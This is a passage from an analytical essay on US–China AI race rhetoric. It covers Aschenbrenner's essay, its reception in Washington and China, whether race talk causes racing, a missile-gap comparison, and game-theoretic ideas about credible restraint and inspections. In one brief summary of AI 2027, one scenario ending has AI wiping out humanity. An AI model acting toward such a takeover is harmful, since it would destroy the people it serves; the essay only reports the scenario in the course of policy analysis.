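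His own description of the United States puts more weight on fear. He writes that with a lead of only two months, the country would "almost certainly race" through the most dangerous stage because of what China might do, whereas a two-year lead would give it time to make its systems safer.

In Aschenbrenner's plan, the United States waits until it is clearly going to win before offering China a deal. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence in return for a promise of noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits. Aschenbrenner thinks China would agree because it would know it had lost.

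This plan still depends on China trusting the United States. Suppose the deal is worth 3 to China if the United States keeps its promise and 0 if it doesn't. A joint race is worth 2, so China should stay out of the race and wait for the deal only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the United States will keep its promise. That happens to equal the restraint threshold, but this trust may be harder to earn, because a victorious United States could break its promise without fear of retaliation.

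*The Project*, the chapter on the American government's role, predicts a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, describes this as a call for the largest peacetime nationalisation in American history. That is a little unfair, because Aschenbrenner expected an arrangement closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing.

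Aschenbrenner says that his main claim is a forecast, not a recommendation, but he also calls the project "the only sane" option and thinks an early start would be better. Either way, a Chinese reader learns that a well-connected American expects the United States to race, so the distinction may not reassure them.

### Who read it in Washington

The essay soon reached people who follow policy. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) summarised it within three weeks of its release, and Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, ran a reply in August. Donald Trump's daughter Ivanka shared the essay on social media. *Panda vs. Eagle*, a critical reply published soon afterwards, says the essay took "the AI policy bubble by storm".

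Fortune reports that policymakers and national security officials also circulated the essay, but doesn't name any of them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, told the magazine he had sensed that some general would read it and decide it required action, but this was a guess about a future reader. Officials very probably read the essay, but this evidence doesn't show which ones or what they did next.

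*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on securing such a project, says the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence "hit the mainstream" with Aschenbrenner's essay. The same passage mentions the Commission's recommendation, but doesn't say the commissioners took the idea from him. Given the timing, they could have, but the comparison was older than his essay. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

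Some of the people who now shape American policy reject the main premise of *Situational Awareness*, that AGI is imminent. Transformer quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, as calling that idea "a distraction". A Chinese official who treated the essay as a guide to the Trump administration would probably overestimate how much officials there cared about reaching AGI first.

### Other essays, other guesses about the rival

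Aschenbrenner hopes that a losing China would accept a deal. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect a losing state to resort to sabotage before its rival can win. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. If every state expects an aggressive bid for dominance to provoke sabotage, perhaps none will attempt one. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they argue that Xi Jinping would not "stand idly by" if an American monopoly were imminent.

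Sabotage is a third choice that the simple race model leaves out, and it also depends on beliefs about beliefs. Suppose the United States holds back because it fears sabotage. If Chinese leaders don't realise this, they may suspect a secret American project and attack data centres that posed no threat to them.

In March 2025 Fortune presented the paper as a warning against an all-or-nothing battle for dominance. But Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the two sides to stop by agreement. A critical post, *Superintelligence Strategy: A Pragmatic Path to Doom*, quotes them as calling a moratorium "aspirational, but not a viable plan". RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) commented on the paper in detail in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*.

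*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, presents the race as a story. The Chinese government gathers the country's AI research around a company called DeepCent, and Chinese spies steal an American model. In one ending, AI wipes out humanity. In the other, a small American committee makes its AI safe just in time and negotiates with a weaker Chinese superintelligence.

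The scenario also has China waking up to AGI by mid-2026, as *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* notes. That date has passed with no clear public sign that this happened. Transformer points out that China's five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI, and that the AI+ Initiative doesn't mention AGI.

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In RAND's repeated game, restraint is harder to sustain when both sides think AGI is near. The new forecast could therefore make a race more likely if both governments believed it, even if its authors wanted to encourage caution.

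Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposes an "entente" of democracies that would develop AI quickly, keep advanced chips from their adversaries and share the benefits with countries that supported them. Amodei hopes that even the worst adversaries would eventually see that they were better off taking this bargain than fighting "a superior foe", in a passage that Max Tegmark quotes in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). China would have to trust the coalition's promise, as it would the one in Aschenbrenner's plan.

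Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 with *The Adolescence of Technology*, which warns that the CCP has a clear path to an AI-enabled "totalitarian nightmare". Chinese officials who knew these essays had a further reason to distrust his September 2026 call for a slowdown.

### What Chinese readers saw

The best evidence about Chinese readers comes from AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), which examines more than 60 mainland Chinese sources on four of these essays.

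| | Chinese articles found | Likely total readership | State-affiliated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Situational Awareness** | 13 | Hundreds of thousands | None found |
| **Superintelligence Strategy** | 6 | Hundreds of thousands | A state-backed think tank |
| **AI 2027** | More than 20 | Over 1 million | The Paper, a state media outlet |
| **The Adolescence of Technology** | More than 20 | Over 1 million | The Paper |

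All four essays appear to be freely accessible in China, and 85% of the sources took no position on them. Only 43% mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of every essay. The share was 60% for *AI 2027* and 18% for *The Adolescence of Technology*.

Some of the omissions look deliberate. A financial news site published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay without the paragraph that singled out the CCP as a threat. Another translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". One of the first articles on *AI 2027* gave a timeline with every reference to China removed. According to AI Frontiers, individual writers and editors probably made these choices, partly to avoid trouble and partly because their readers care more about technology than geopolitics.

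Readers of the English originals saw the rest. On the question-and-answer site Zhihu, a thread about *AI 2027* drew more than 155,000 views within days. Many commenters objected to its portrayal of China, and some suspected that it was written to influence American policy. A blogger on Tencent News kept the line about China waking up in mid-2026 and joked that China had woken up ahead of schedule.

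As a result, many Chinese readers learned that prominent Americans expect dangerous superintelligence soon, but not that some of them want to build it before China does. An American who knew only that the essays were popular in China might wrongly assume that most readers there had seen the hostile passages. Chinese specialists on the United States can presumably read the originals, so the cuts probably have less effect on what officials know.

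None of this shows that a Chinese leader read *Situational Awareness*. AI Frontiers suggests that the commentators who covered these essays may influence policymakers, and cites research by Matt Sheehan on how Chinese academics and journalists bring foreign debates into AI regulation. The essay could plausibly have reached officials this way, but nobody has shown that it did. The closest thing to an official response is the think tank's discussion of *Superintelligence Strategy*.

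### Does a rebuttal weaken the idea of a race?

Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, thinks AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it, so he calls the contest a "suicide race" in which both sides lose massively if either finishes.

In the race example, this would make every outcome except joint restraint worth 0 to both governments. Restraint would then be worth 4p on average and racing would be worth 0, so a government should hold back if it saw any chance that its rival would too. Tegmark therefore wants each country to adopt strict safety standards out of self-interest, while going "full steam ahead" with AI tools that people can control.

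He also says that an American push for AGI "virtually guarantees" that China will follow. But if Chinese leaders saw the payoffs as he does, they would have no reason to follow. His two claims are consistent only if Chinese leaders see less danger than he does, or think that joining the race would reduce the danger.

Other critics dispute what Aschenbrenner calls "AGI realism", the view that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that America must lead. They argue that nothing is a security threat until people decide to treat it as one, and that governments could treat AI that helps make biological weapons as a threat without doing the same for all AI progress. They also doubt that better technology guarantees victory, since most wars are limited and the United States lost in Afghanistan despite its enormous technological advantage.

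A rebuttal has to describe the view it opposes, which spreads that view further. *Please Don't Win the AI Race* opens with Trump's declaration that America started the race and will win it. Tegmark reports that the entente strategy is "gaining traction" in American and allied circles. A Chinese reader might find this more convincing from him than from a supporter, because he has no reason to exaggerate the strategy's popularity, except perhaps to raise the alarm.

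The effect also depends on what the critic denies. Tegmark argues that racing is unwise, which doesn't contradict the claim that Americans are racing. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue in The Wire China that China isn't racing to AGI and that the actual race is between American companies. If American officials believe them, they will expect more restraint from China.

But a rebuttal that persuades people in private may not be enough. Even if the article convinces American officials, they may still race if they think *Situational Awareness* has led China to expect them to. The article would have to become about as well known as the essay, and each side would have to know that the other had seen it.

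A public rebuttal can help even before it becomes that famous. Tegmark's essay makes it harder to believe that everyone who takes AGI seriously wants to race, just as one confused student's question in a silent lecture makes it harder to believe that everyone else understands. But the AI Frontiers study covers none of these rebuttals, so it can't show whether they reached the Chinese readers who saw the original essays.

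### The five questions

1. Did both governments receive *Situational Awareness*? American officials almost certainly did, if Fortune is right. In China, hundreds of thousands of people probably read about it, but nobody has documented an official among them.

2. Does each know that the other received it? Chinese readers can easily learn that the essay is famous in the United States, especially since a second wave of Chinese coverage followed the success of Aschenbrenner's hedge fund. Americans have had good evidence of the Chinese readership only since AI Frontiers published its study in May 2026. Neither government can be sure which of the other's officials read it.

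3. Do they read it alike? Many Americans read it as a call to action on national security. Some Chinese readers took it as investment advice. In a post on the crypto news site ChainCatcher, giantcutie666 (2026) announced that anyone who had understood it a year earlier must be financially free by now.

4. Do they believe it? According to a spokesperson for the fund, Aschenbrenner has almost all of his net worth in it, so he probably means what he says about the growth of AI. But the fund invests in chips, power and data centres, which can rise in value whether or not China is racing. His investments are therefore no evidence about China, and they give a suspicious reader a reason to think that he profits from talk of a race.

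5. Which proposition became common knowledge? Among people who work on AI policy in the United States, it is probably close to common knowledge that some influential insiders expect a race with China and want America to win. The essay can't have established that China was racing in 2024, because Aschenbrenner wrote that it had yet to wake up. A reader who remembers the word "race" and forgets that detail will credit him with evidence he never claimed to have.

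## Whether race talk causes racing

Presidents, commissioners and essayists have announced an AI race between the United States and China. Their statements may have changed what governments do and sped up AI development, or they may only have described what governments and companies were going to do anyway.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, treat talk of an AI race as a danger separate from that of an actual race. They warn that either could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. They also accept that the talk reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

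Race talk could do this harm at home or abroad. At home, an official who thinks that safety rules will let China win may drop the rules, even if China isn't racing. Abroad, the talk may convince a rival that it has to race too. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) concludes that a race makes precautions less likely whether it is real or "a mere narrative". When these papers came out, there was little AI policy to test the idea on, but there is more now.

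### Is China racing to AGI?

Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argues that the US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important ways remains one, because a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He says that the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West, and that many of its promoters stand to gain from investments or looser rules. He also fears that the story could become self-fulfilling.

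Part of the case rests on the Chinese policy documents that he and Kristy Loke discuss in The Wire China. Transformer adds that the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a large state-led AGI project would require. China's main economic planning agency compares AI to the steam engine and electricity, which were useful because they spread through whole economies. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds less like the end point of a race.

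The spending figures also suggest different priorities. The Chinese developer Zhipu raised around $2 billion from investors and its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Four American companies planned to spend about $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each.

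Transformer's article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it isn't independent support for his view. But others have reached similar conclusions. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told a congressional committee that some Chinese companies talk about AGI, but Chinese policymakers are more focused on several other AI races, such as making models more efficient. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

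People who think the race is real often mean something broader than a race to AGI. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, and points to the best models, computing power and talent. Wong (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, sees China's diplomacy on AI rules as a way to gain a technological lead, because the country that sets the standards has an advantage. Both could be right even if Beijing has no AGI project. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, argues that the competition is real but that Washington's picture of a decisive race to AGI needs closer examination.

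"Fiction" therefore seems too strong for the rivalry as a whole, though it may be fair for the claim that Beijing is sprinting to AGI. The bigger problem with Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence is that low spending might show that Chinese leaders have other priorities, or only that they can't buy enough chips. Brookings notes that American export controls and a shortage of capital limit how much computing power Chinese laboratories can get.

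### Three explanations

If race talk and racing have increased together, there are at least three possible explanations, and they make different predictions. Talk may cause racing. Racing may also lead to more talk, because officials describe and defend what they are already doing. Or commercial rivalry and technical progress may cause both.

| | Timing | Budgets | After a prominent statement |
|---|---|---|---|
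| **Talk causes racing** | Development speeds up after the talk, even without news of a rival's progress | Spending rises most where decision-makers heard the talk and believed it | Officials change their plans and cite the statement |
| **Racing causes talk** | Programmes start first and talk follows | Governments commit the money before the speech | Little changes, because the plans already existed |
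| **Markets and technical progress cause both** | Talk and development both jump after a breakthrough | Company spending follows expected profits | Little changes unless a breakthrough comes at about the same time |

More than one explanation can be true, and they can reinforce each other. Timing can also mislead, because governments usually announce a programme before they spend money on it, so a speech can precede the spending even if it changed nobody's mind.

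Talk may also fail to change a government's behavior because the government already distrusts its rival. In the race example, a government that sees a 40% chance of restraint by its rival will race. If a hostile speech lowers its estimate to 30%, it will still race, and an observer will see no effect. The same speech could lead a government that started at 70% to race.

### What changed after 2024

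China's public plans don't suggest that the American essays and the Commission's 2024 proposal pushed it into a race to AGI. Neither the AI+ Initiative nor the 2026 five-year plan, both of which came later, commits the country to building AGI.

China did increase its support for AI in this period, but Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke connect this to Chinese technical progress. In 2024 Zhipu and DeepSeek released models that matched leading Western ones, and the government then pushed harder for businesses to adopt AI. That fits the third explanation. China's work on safety also continued, and in February 2025 Chinese experts, with government support, launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

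This is evidence against a large and rapid Chinese response to American talk, but not against a secret or slower one. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference when the White House published its AI plan in July 2025. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark from one meeting, but it is direct testimony that American talk can weaken Chinese advocates of restraint, and that harm might not show up in a budget for years.

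The American record is a better test because more of it is public. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans". It called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and for tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, which was still less than half of what the commission wanted.

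In October 2022 the Biden administration broadly restricted chip exports to China. Transformer reports that WIRED traced the key work to a small group of people, one of whom had worked at the commission. The controls came out a month before ChatGPT, so public excitement about chatbots can't explain them. This episode is probably the best American evidence that talk influences policy. However, the people who wrote the policy may have held the same views before the commission published anything, in which case the report and the controls had a common cause.

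Sometimes the talk came too late to have caused the decision. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, the same day DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks then said R1 showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke the order. A general fear of China may have influenced Trump, but Sacks used R1 to justify the decision afterwards.

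### Who pays for the race

Most of the money for advanced AI in the United States comes from companies, which would have strong reasons to spend it even without Chinese competition. Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI in 2025. It competes with Google, Amazon and Meta, and each of them risks losing customers if it falls behind. In 2017, Sam Altman warned about a Chinese AGI project and argued that OpenAI needed billions from the government, but OpenAI later got billions from Microsoft instead.

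Technical progress can also speed up a rival without any race talk. Lawfare points out that AI knowledge leaks because competitors quickly copy and reverse-engineer each other's work. A company that moves ahead therefore often helps its competitors advance too.

But race talk can still have some effect by keeping regulation away. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) describes China as an "all-purpose bogeyman" in American arguments against slowing down. Opponents of a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models warned that it would let China take the lead. When the White House asked for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal. Several of these proposals would have benefited OpenAI even without a Chinese rival. So the companies' spending mostly supports the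 third explanation, while their lobbying, if it works, gives some support to the first. Nobody has shown how much of the lighter regulation is due to this lobbying.

### Acts that speak louder

Chinese officials can judge American intentions better from what the United States lets China buy than from speeches. The Biden administration imposed the chip controls, and Axios reported that its senior officials talked about beating China far more in private than in public. The Trump administration has been much more vocal about the race, yet more willing to sell chips to China. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) describes the Trump administration's plan to let Nvidia and AMD sell chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Chris McGuire reported in a Council on Foreign Relations briefing that the administration would also approve exports of Nvidia's H200 chips.

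Whether it makes sense to sell chips to the other side depends on what winning means. It makes little sense if winning means reaching AGI first, and Dario Amodei called it "mortgaging our future". But Sacks defines winning as the world running on American technology, and by that definition the sales make sense. A Chinese official who looked at the chip sales and ignored the speeches might conclude that the Trump administration was less committed to an AGI race than the previous one.

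Some evidence suggests that the controls themselves encouraged racing. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American controls and Chinese responses make each other worse. According to Phenomenal World (2025), the Biden-era restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, however, so neither judgment establishes what China would have done without the controls.

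The race example shows how speeches and acts can combine. Suppose Chinese officials think there is an 80% chance that the United States is a conditional restrainer. They think a committed racer would cut off chips 90% of the time and a conditional restrainer 45% of the time. When the United States cuts off chips, their estimate falls to 67%, exactly the restraint threshold. The president then promises to win the race. The officials think a committed racer would certainly say this and a conditional restrainer would say it 90% of the time, so their estimate falls to 64% and China races. The speech would get the blame because it came last, even though the chip controls caused most of the fall in the officials' estimate.

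### The missile gap

Historians know much more about an earlier race that many Americans believed they were losing. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies then badly overestimated how many missiles would follow. The official estimates come from an internal history by Howard Stoertz in a CIA file (1970), and the last figure comes from an encyclopedia article, *Missile gap*.

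| When | Estimate of Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| **December 1957** | Up to 500 by some point between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| **February 1960** | 140–200 launchers by mid-1961 |
| **September 1961** | 10–25 launchers at that time |
| **Known today** | 4 |

The February 1960 estimate was therefore 35 to 50 times too high. The analysts had good evidence about Soviet missile tests but very little about production. The CIA (1961) acknowledged that estimates of missile numbers relied heavily on indirect evidence and on ideas about how the Soviet military thought. The analysts decided that the Soviets could have deployed missiles even though there was no firm evidence that they had. Mike Kuiken defended the Commission's AGI proposal in much the same way.

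Soviet leaders encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. This was false, but a CIA paper that June accepted it as fact, according to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. The US Air Force, which had the most to gain from a large Soviet missile force, expected the Soviets to have about 200 ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50. Someone leaked the Air Force's view to Congress, and John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

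Stoertz concludes that the intelligence estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. He blames the real Soviet advances of 1957 and public comparisons of expected Soviet missiles with planned American ones. He worked for the CIA, so he had some reason to spread the blame, but his account is plausible because the estimates were secret and the public knew of them mostly through leaks and political argument.

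Satellites settled the question of which side had more missiles. The first fully successful one, in August 1960, took more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes. A Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovskiy, also told the Americans that Khrushchev was bluffing. America was ahead, and probably had been since 1959.

### What the United States built

After the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or sped up about a dozen programmes for long-range attack. Real news and exaggerated fear both contributed, so this can't show the effect of talk alone. Kennedy's first months in office are more informative. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, recalls in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that he needed only three or four weeks to find that the missile gap was actually in America's favour. The United States had about 6,000 strategic warheads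 and the Soviet Union about 300. He told reporters this at a meeting he believed was off the record, and it was in the newspaper that afternoon.

He may remember things as more settled than they were. Most of those warheads were for bombers, and according to a CIA briefing draft from 14 February 1961, nobody yet knew how many ICBMs the Soviets had.

Six weeks later, Kennedy asked for a larger missile force anyway, in his *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* (1961). He wanted 29 submarines armed with Polaris missiles instead of 19, and twice the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. He described the spare capacity as insurance against an uncertain future. McNamara reported in his *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967) that the United States had 41 of the submarines and 1,000 Minuteman launchers.

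Talk of a gap can't explain all of the build-up. The Eisenhower administration had already planned 19 of the 41 submarines, and the build-up went on for years after the satellites had disproved the gap. In 1967 McNamara said the United States had to plan for the worst plausible case, which made Soviet intentions "in a sense" irrelevant. A government that thinks this way will build a great deal whether or not anyone talks of a gap. Such talk may still have made a large force easier to justify to Congress and harder to cut back later.

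Khrushchev's boast is the best evidence here that talk can cause racing. American analysts believed his false public claim, and it contributed to a scare that helped the United States pull further ahead. The American response could also have created the danger that Americans feared. The *National Intelligence Estimate* published by the Office of the Historian predicted that Soviet missile plans after 1961 would depend heavily on what the United States built. The CIA (1960) thought that Soviet planners could learn enough about American programmes from open sources to make their own estimates, so the Americans knew that they had a Soviet audience.

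### How far the comparison carries over

The missile gap resembles the AI race in that the evidence was thin, some people had an interest in raising alarm, and people tended not to be reassured by a lack of evidence. But the two also differ in important ways.

Khrushchev claimed to be winning, and Americans in 1959 believed him. Chinese officials, by contrast, mostly deny that they are in this kind of race. Their denials may be deceptive, but Americans who say today that China is racing to AGI have to argue against much of what China says.

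The market matters even more. Governments were the only customers for ICBMs, so what US officials believed about the Soviet Union largely determined how many the United States bought. AI companies would still spend enormous sums even if every US official believed that China had no interest in AGI. Correcting a false belief about a rival would therefore slow AI less than it could have slowed missile production.

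It would also be harder to correct. Rendall and colleagues note that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles. A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show whether its computers are training a frontier model or running a shopping app. Kennedy could also buy spare production capacity and leave it idle, whereas a company that has borrowed billions to build a data centre will want to use it.

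### The strength of the evidence

There is decent evidence that race talk affects US policy arguments, and suggestive evidence that it helped bring about the export controls. The evidence that it has made China race is weak, partly because it isn't clear that China is racing to AGI. Most of the growth in company spending has a simpler commercial explanation. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes a 2026 collection of Cambridge essays whose contributors warn that talk of an AI race can become self-fulfilling. The theory supports this warning, and the missile gap shows that something similar can happen, but nobody has yet shown it happening between Washington and Beijing.

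Researchers could collect some of the missing evidence fairly easily by comparing what AI companies tell investors with what they tell Congress. If a company cites China when it wants fewer rules but hardly mentions China when explaining its spending to investors, China probably isn't why it is spending the money.

Researchers could also run an experiment with Chinese policy specialists and show a random half an American promise to win the race. All the specialists would then estimate the chance of American restraint, say what they thought Americans expected of China, and recommend a pace for Chinese AI development. This would measure the effect on beliefs directly, though specialists may answer differently from the officials who decide.

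Among past statements, the Commission's annual reports provide a better test than most speeches. They come out every November regardless of recent events in AI, so a change in Chinese policy soon afterwards is less likely to be a response to a breakthrough that also prompted the report. The sale of H200 chips offers another test. If the Chinese government gathers the new chips into one large AGI project, a shortage of chips had probably held it back. If the chips spread across ordinary businesses, Ó hÉigeartaigh's account of Chinese priorities will look stronger.

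The most useful evidence would be records of what each government's leaders read, believed and decided. The CIA did not release Stoertz's history of the missile gap until 2005, 44 years after satellites had settled whether the gap existed, and the Chinese government may never release anything similar.

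## Making restraint common knowledge

Two governments that want to avoid a race could start by telling each other so. Robert Aumann explained in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) why this might achieve nothing, even if both would prefer joint restraint.

Suppose Chinese officials promise, just before both sides choose, that China will hold back. Whether or not they mean it, they want the United States to hold back, because American restraint raises China's payoff from 0 to 4 if China holds back and from 2 to 3 if it races. They would therefore make the same promise either way, so American officials learn nothing from it. If those officials were less than two-thirds sure of Chinese restraint before the promise, they will still race after it.

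This argument doesn't require anyone to be a committed racer. A conditional restrainer that had decided to race out of fear would also promise restraint, hoping to get 3 instead of 2. Aumann's payoffs were 9, 8, 7 and 0, compared with 4, 3, 2 and 0 in the race example, which puts the threshold even higher, at seven-eighths.

Promises would work better in Chwe's bus example, where staying on is worth 4 to a rider whatever the other one does. A rider who means to stay therefore gains nothing by saying "I'll get off if you do". In the race example, a racing government benefits from its rival's restraint, which makes its promises worthless.

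In *Cheap Talk* (1996), the economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin accepted Aumann's logic but suspected that talk would help a good deal anyway. They call a promise self-signalling if the speaker wants people to believe it only when it is true, and self-committing if a speaker who expects people to believe it does best by keeping it. A promise of restraint isn't self-signalling, for the reason Aumann gave, but it is self-committing. If Chinese officials expect the United States to believe them and hold back, China gets 4 by keeping its word and only 3 by breaking it. If they expect disbelief, a false promise gains them nothing.

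Part of the disagreement is about when a government decides whether to race. If it decided to race before the talks, it loses nothing by falsely promising restraint. If it is still undecided, making the promise may lead it to choose restraint, because the promise gives it a reason to expect restraint in return.

Experiments give some support to both men. In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong and colleagues had pairs choose between a safe option worth 800 points and a risky one worth 1,000 if both chose it and nothing otherwise. In the later rounds, no pair chose the risky option together when the players couldn't communicate. The share rose to 53% when one player could announce a choice beforehand, and to 91% when both could. But the safe option paid 800 whatever the other player did, as in the bus example, so these players had no motive to deceive.

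Later experiments used payoffs more like Aumann's. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000), Gary Charness found that one player's message usually led to the better outcome if the sender wrote it before choosing an action, but less often if the sender chose first. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (2001), Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton found that agreements were fragile when each player wanted the other to cooperate whatever they themselves planned to do.

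Unlike these players, governments have to worry about meeting a committed racer, which limits what promises can achieve. If each government sees an 80% chance that the other is a conditional restrainer, an exchange of promises might be enough to persuade both to show restraint. At 60%, promises can't help, because committed racers would make them too.

### Acts that a racer would not copy

Raising that 60% takes a costly signal, but cost alone isn't enough. Suppose a government could win its rival's trust by burning money in public. A conditional restrainer that expected a joint race would burn as much as 2, the difference in value between a joint race and joint restraint. But a committed racer that values racing alone at 5 would burn as much as 3 to fool its rival, so it would match any amount the conditional restrainer was willing to burn.

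The signal has to lower a racer's payoff more than an honest government's. Opening large data centres to foreign inspectors might do this. An honest government would lose some commercial and military secrets. If that lowers its payoff by 1, it ends up with 3, which is still better than a joint race. A government planning to race would lose the same secrets and probably its head start as well, since the inspectors could find the project. If that lowers its payoff by 4, it ends up with 1 and would have done better to keep the inspectors out.

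Kydd's main example of successful reassurance is the end of the Cold War. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops, without requiring Western cuts in return. Kydd argues that such steps changed Western minds because a Soviet government bent on expansion would not have taken them.

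It is hard to think of an AI equivalent to destroying a missile. A government needs years to replace a missile, but a company can restart a paused training run the same afternoon. A pause is therefore a weaker signal than it looks, unless it comes with something harder to reverse, such as sending chips abroad or letting inspectors stay.

Small first steps have a similar weakness. Suppose two governments agree to restrain themselves on one-tenth of what is at stake, and to go on to the rest if both keep their word. A committed racer that cheats at once gets 5 on the first tenth and, once its rival responds, 2 on the rest, or 2.3 overall. If it complies at first and cheats later, it gets 4 on the first tenth and 5 on the rest, or 4.9 overall, so it does better by waiting. With these payoffs, the first step would have to cover more than three-quarters of the stakes before a committed racer would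 reveal itself by cheating at once. A small step can still be worth taking because it gets officials working together at little risk, but it provides very little evidence that either government would keep a larger agreement.

### Inspections that both sides can see

An act can reassure a rival only if the rival knows about it. When a crew cuts up a missile in front of foreign inspectors, each side sees the act and knows that the other has seen it. Outsiders can't see a laboratory's quiet decision not to train a larger model unless verification turns it into a public event.

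Shared inspections can create common knowledge that spying can't, even when the spying is accurate. Suppose two governments each see a 60% chance that the other is a conditional restrainer. They agree to a short trial limit on training runs, with stakes low enough for a conditional restrainer to risk it. Inspectors from both countries visit the large data centres and give both governments the same report. A conditional restrainer would pass 95% of the time. A committed racer would pass 30% of the time, by hiding its project or waiting until the trial was over. If both governments pass, each one's estimate of the other rises from 60% to about 83%. Each also knows that the other's estimate has risen, because both have read the report.

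If American spies learned the same facts in secret, only the American estimate would rise. China would still race, so the United States would too.

Shared inspections also help when their findings are wrong. Acemoglu and Wolitzky found that rivals recover from errors both can see but may never recover from private ones. If inspectors wrongly report a forbidden training run, the accused government knows what it is accused of and can respond.

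Chips, data centres and very large training runs are the obvious things to count, as in the limits that Barnett describes. A government might refuse inspections because it is hiding a project or only because it fears for its trade secrets, so a refusal is weak evidence of bad faith. Allowing inspections is stronger evidence of good faith.

### The Washington summit

In 2026 the United States and China had their best chance in years to try some of this. Xiao (2026), who helps run an international security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two governments had held no official talks on AI since May 2024. Xiao called for practical cooperation alongside competition.

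Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments should resume talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The first discussion took place that September during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At those talks, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents that threatened national security.

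Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on the last evening, and China's State Council published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

| | White House | State Council |
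|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
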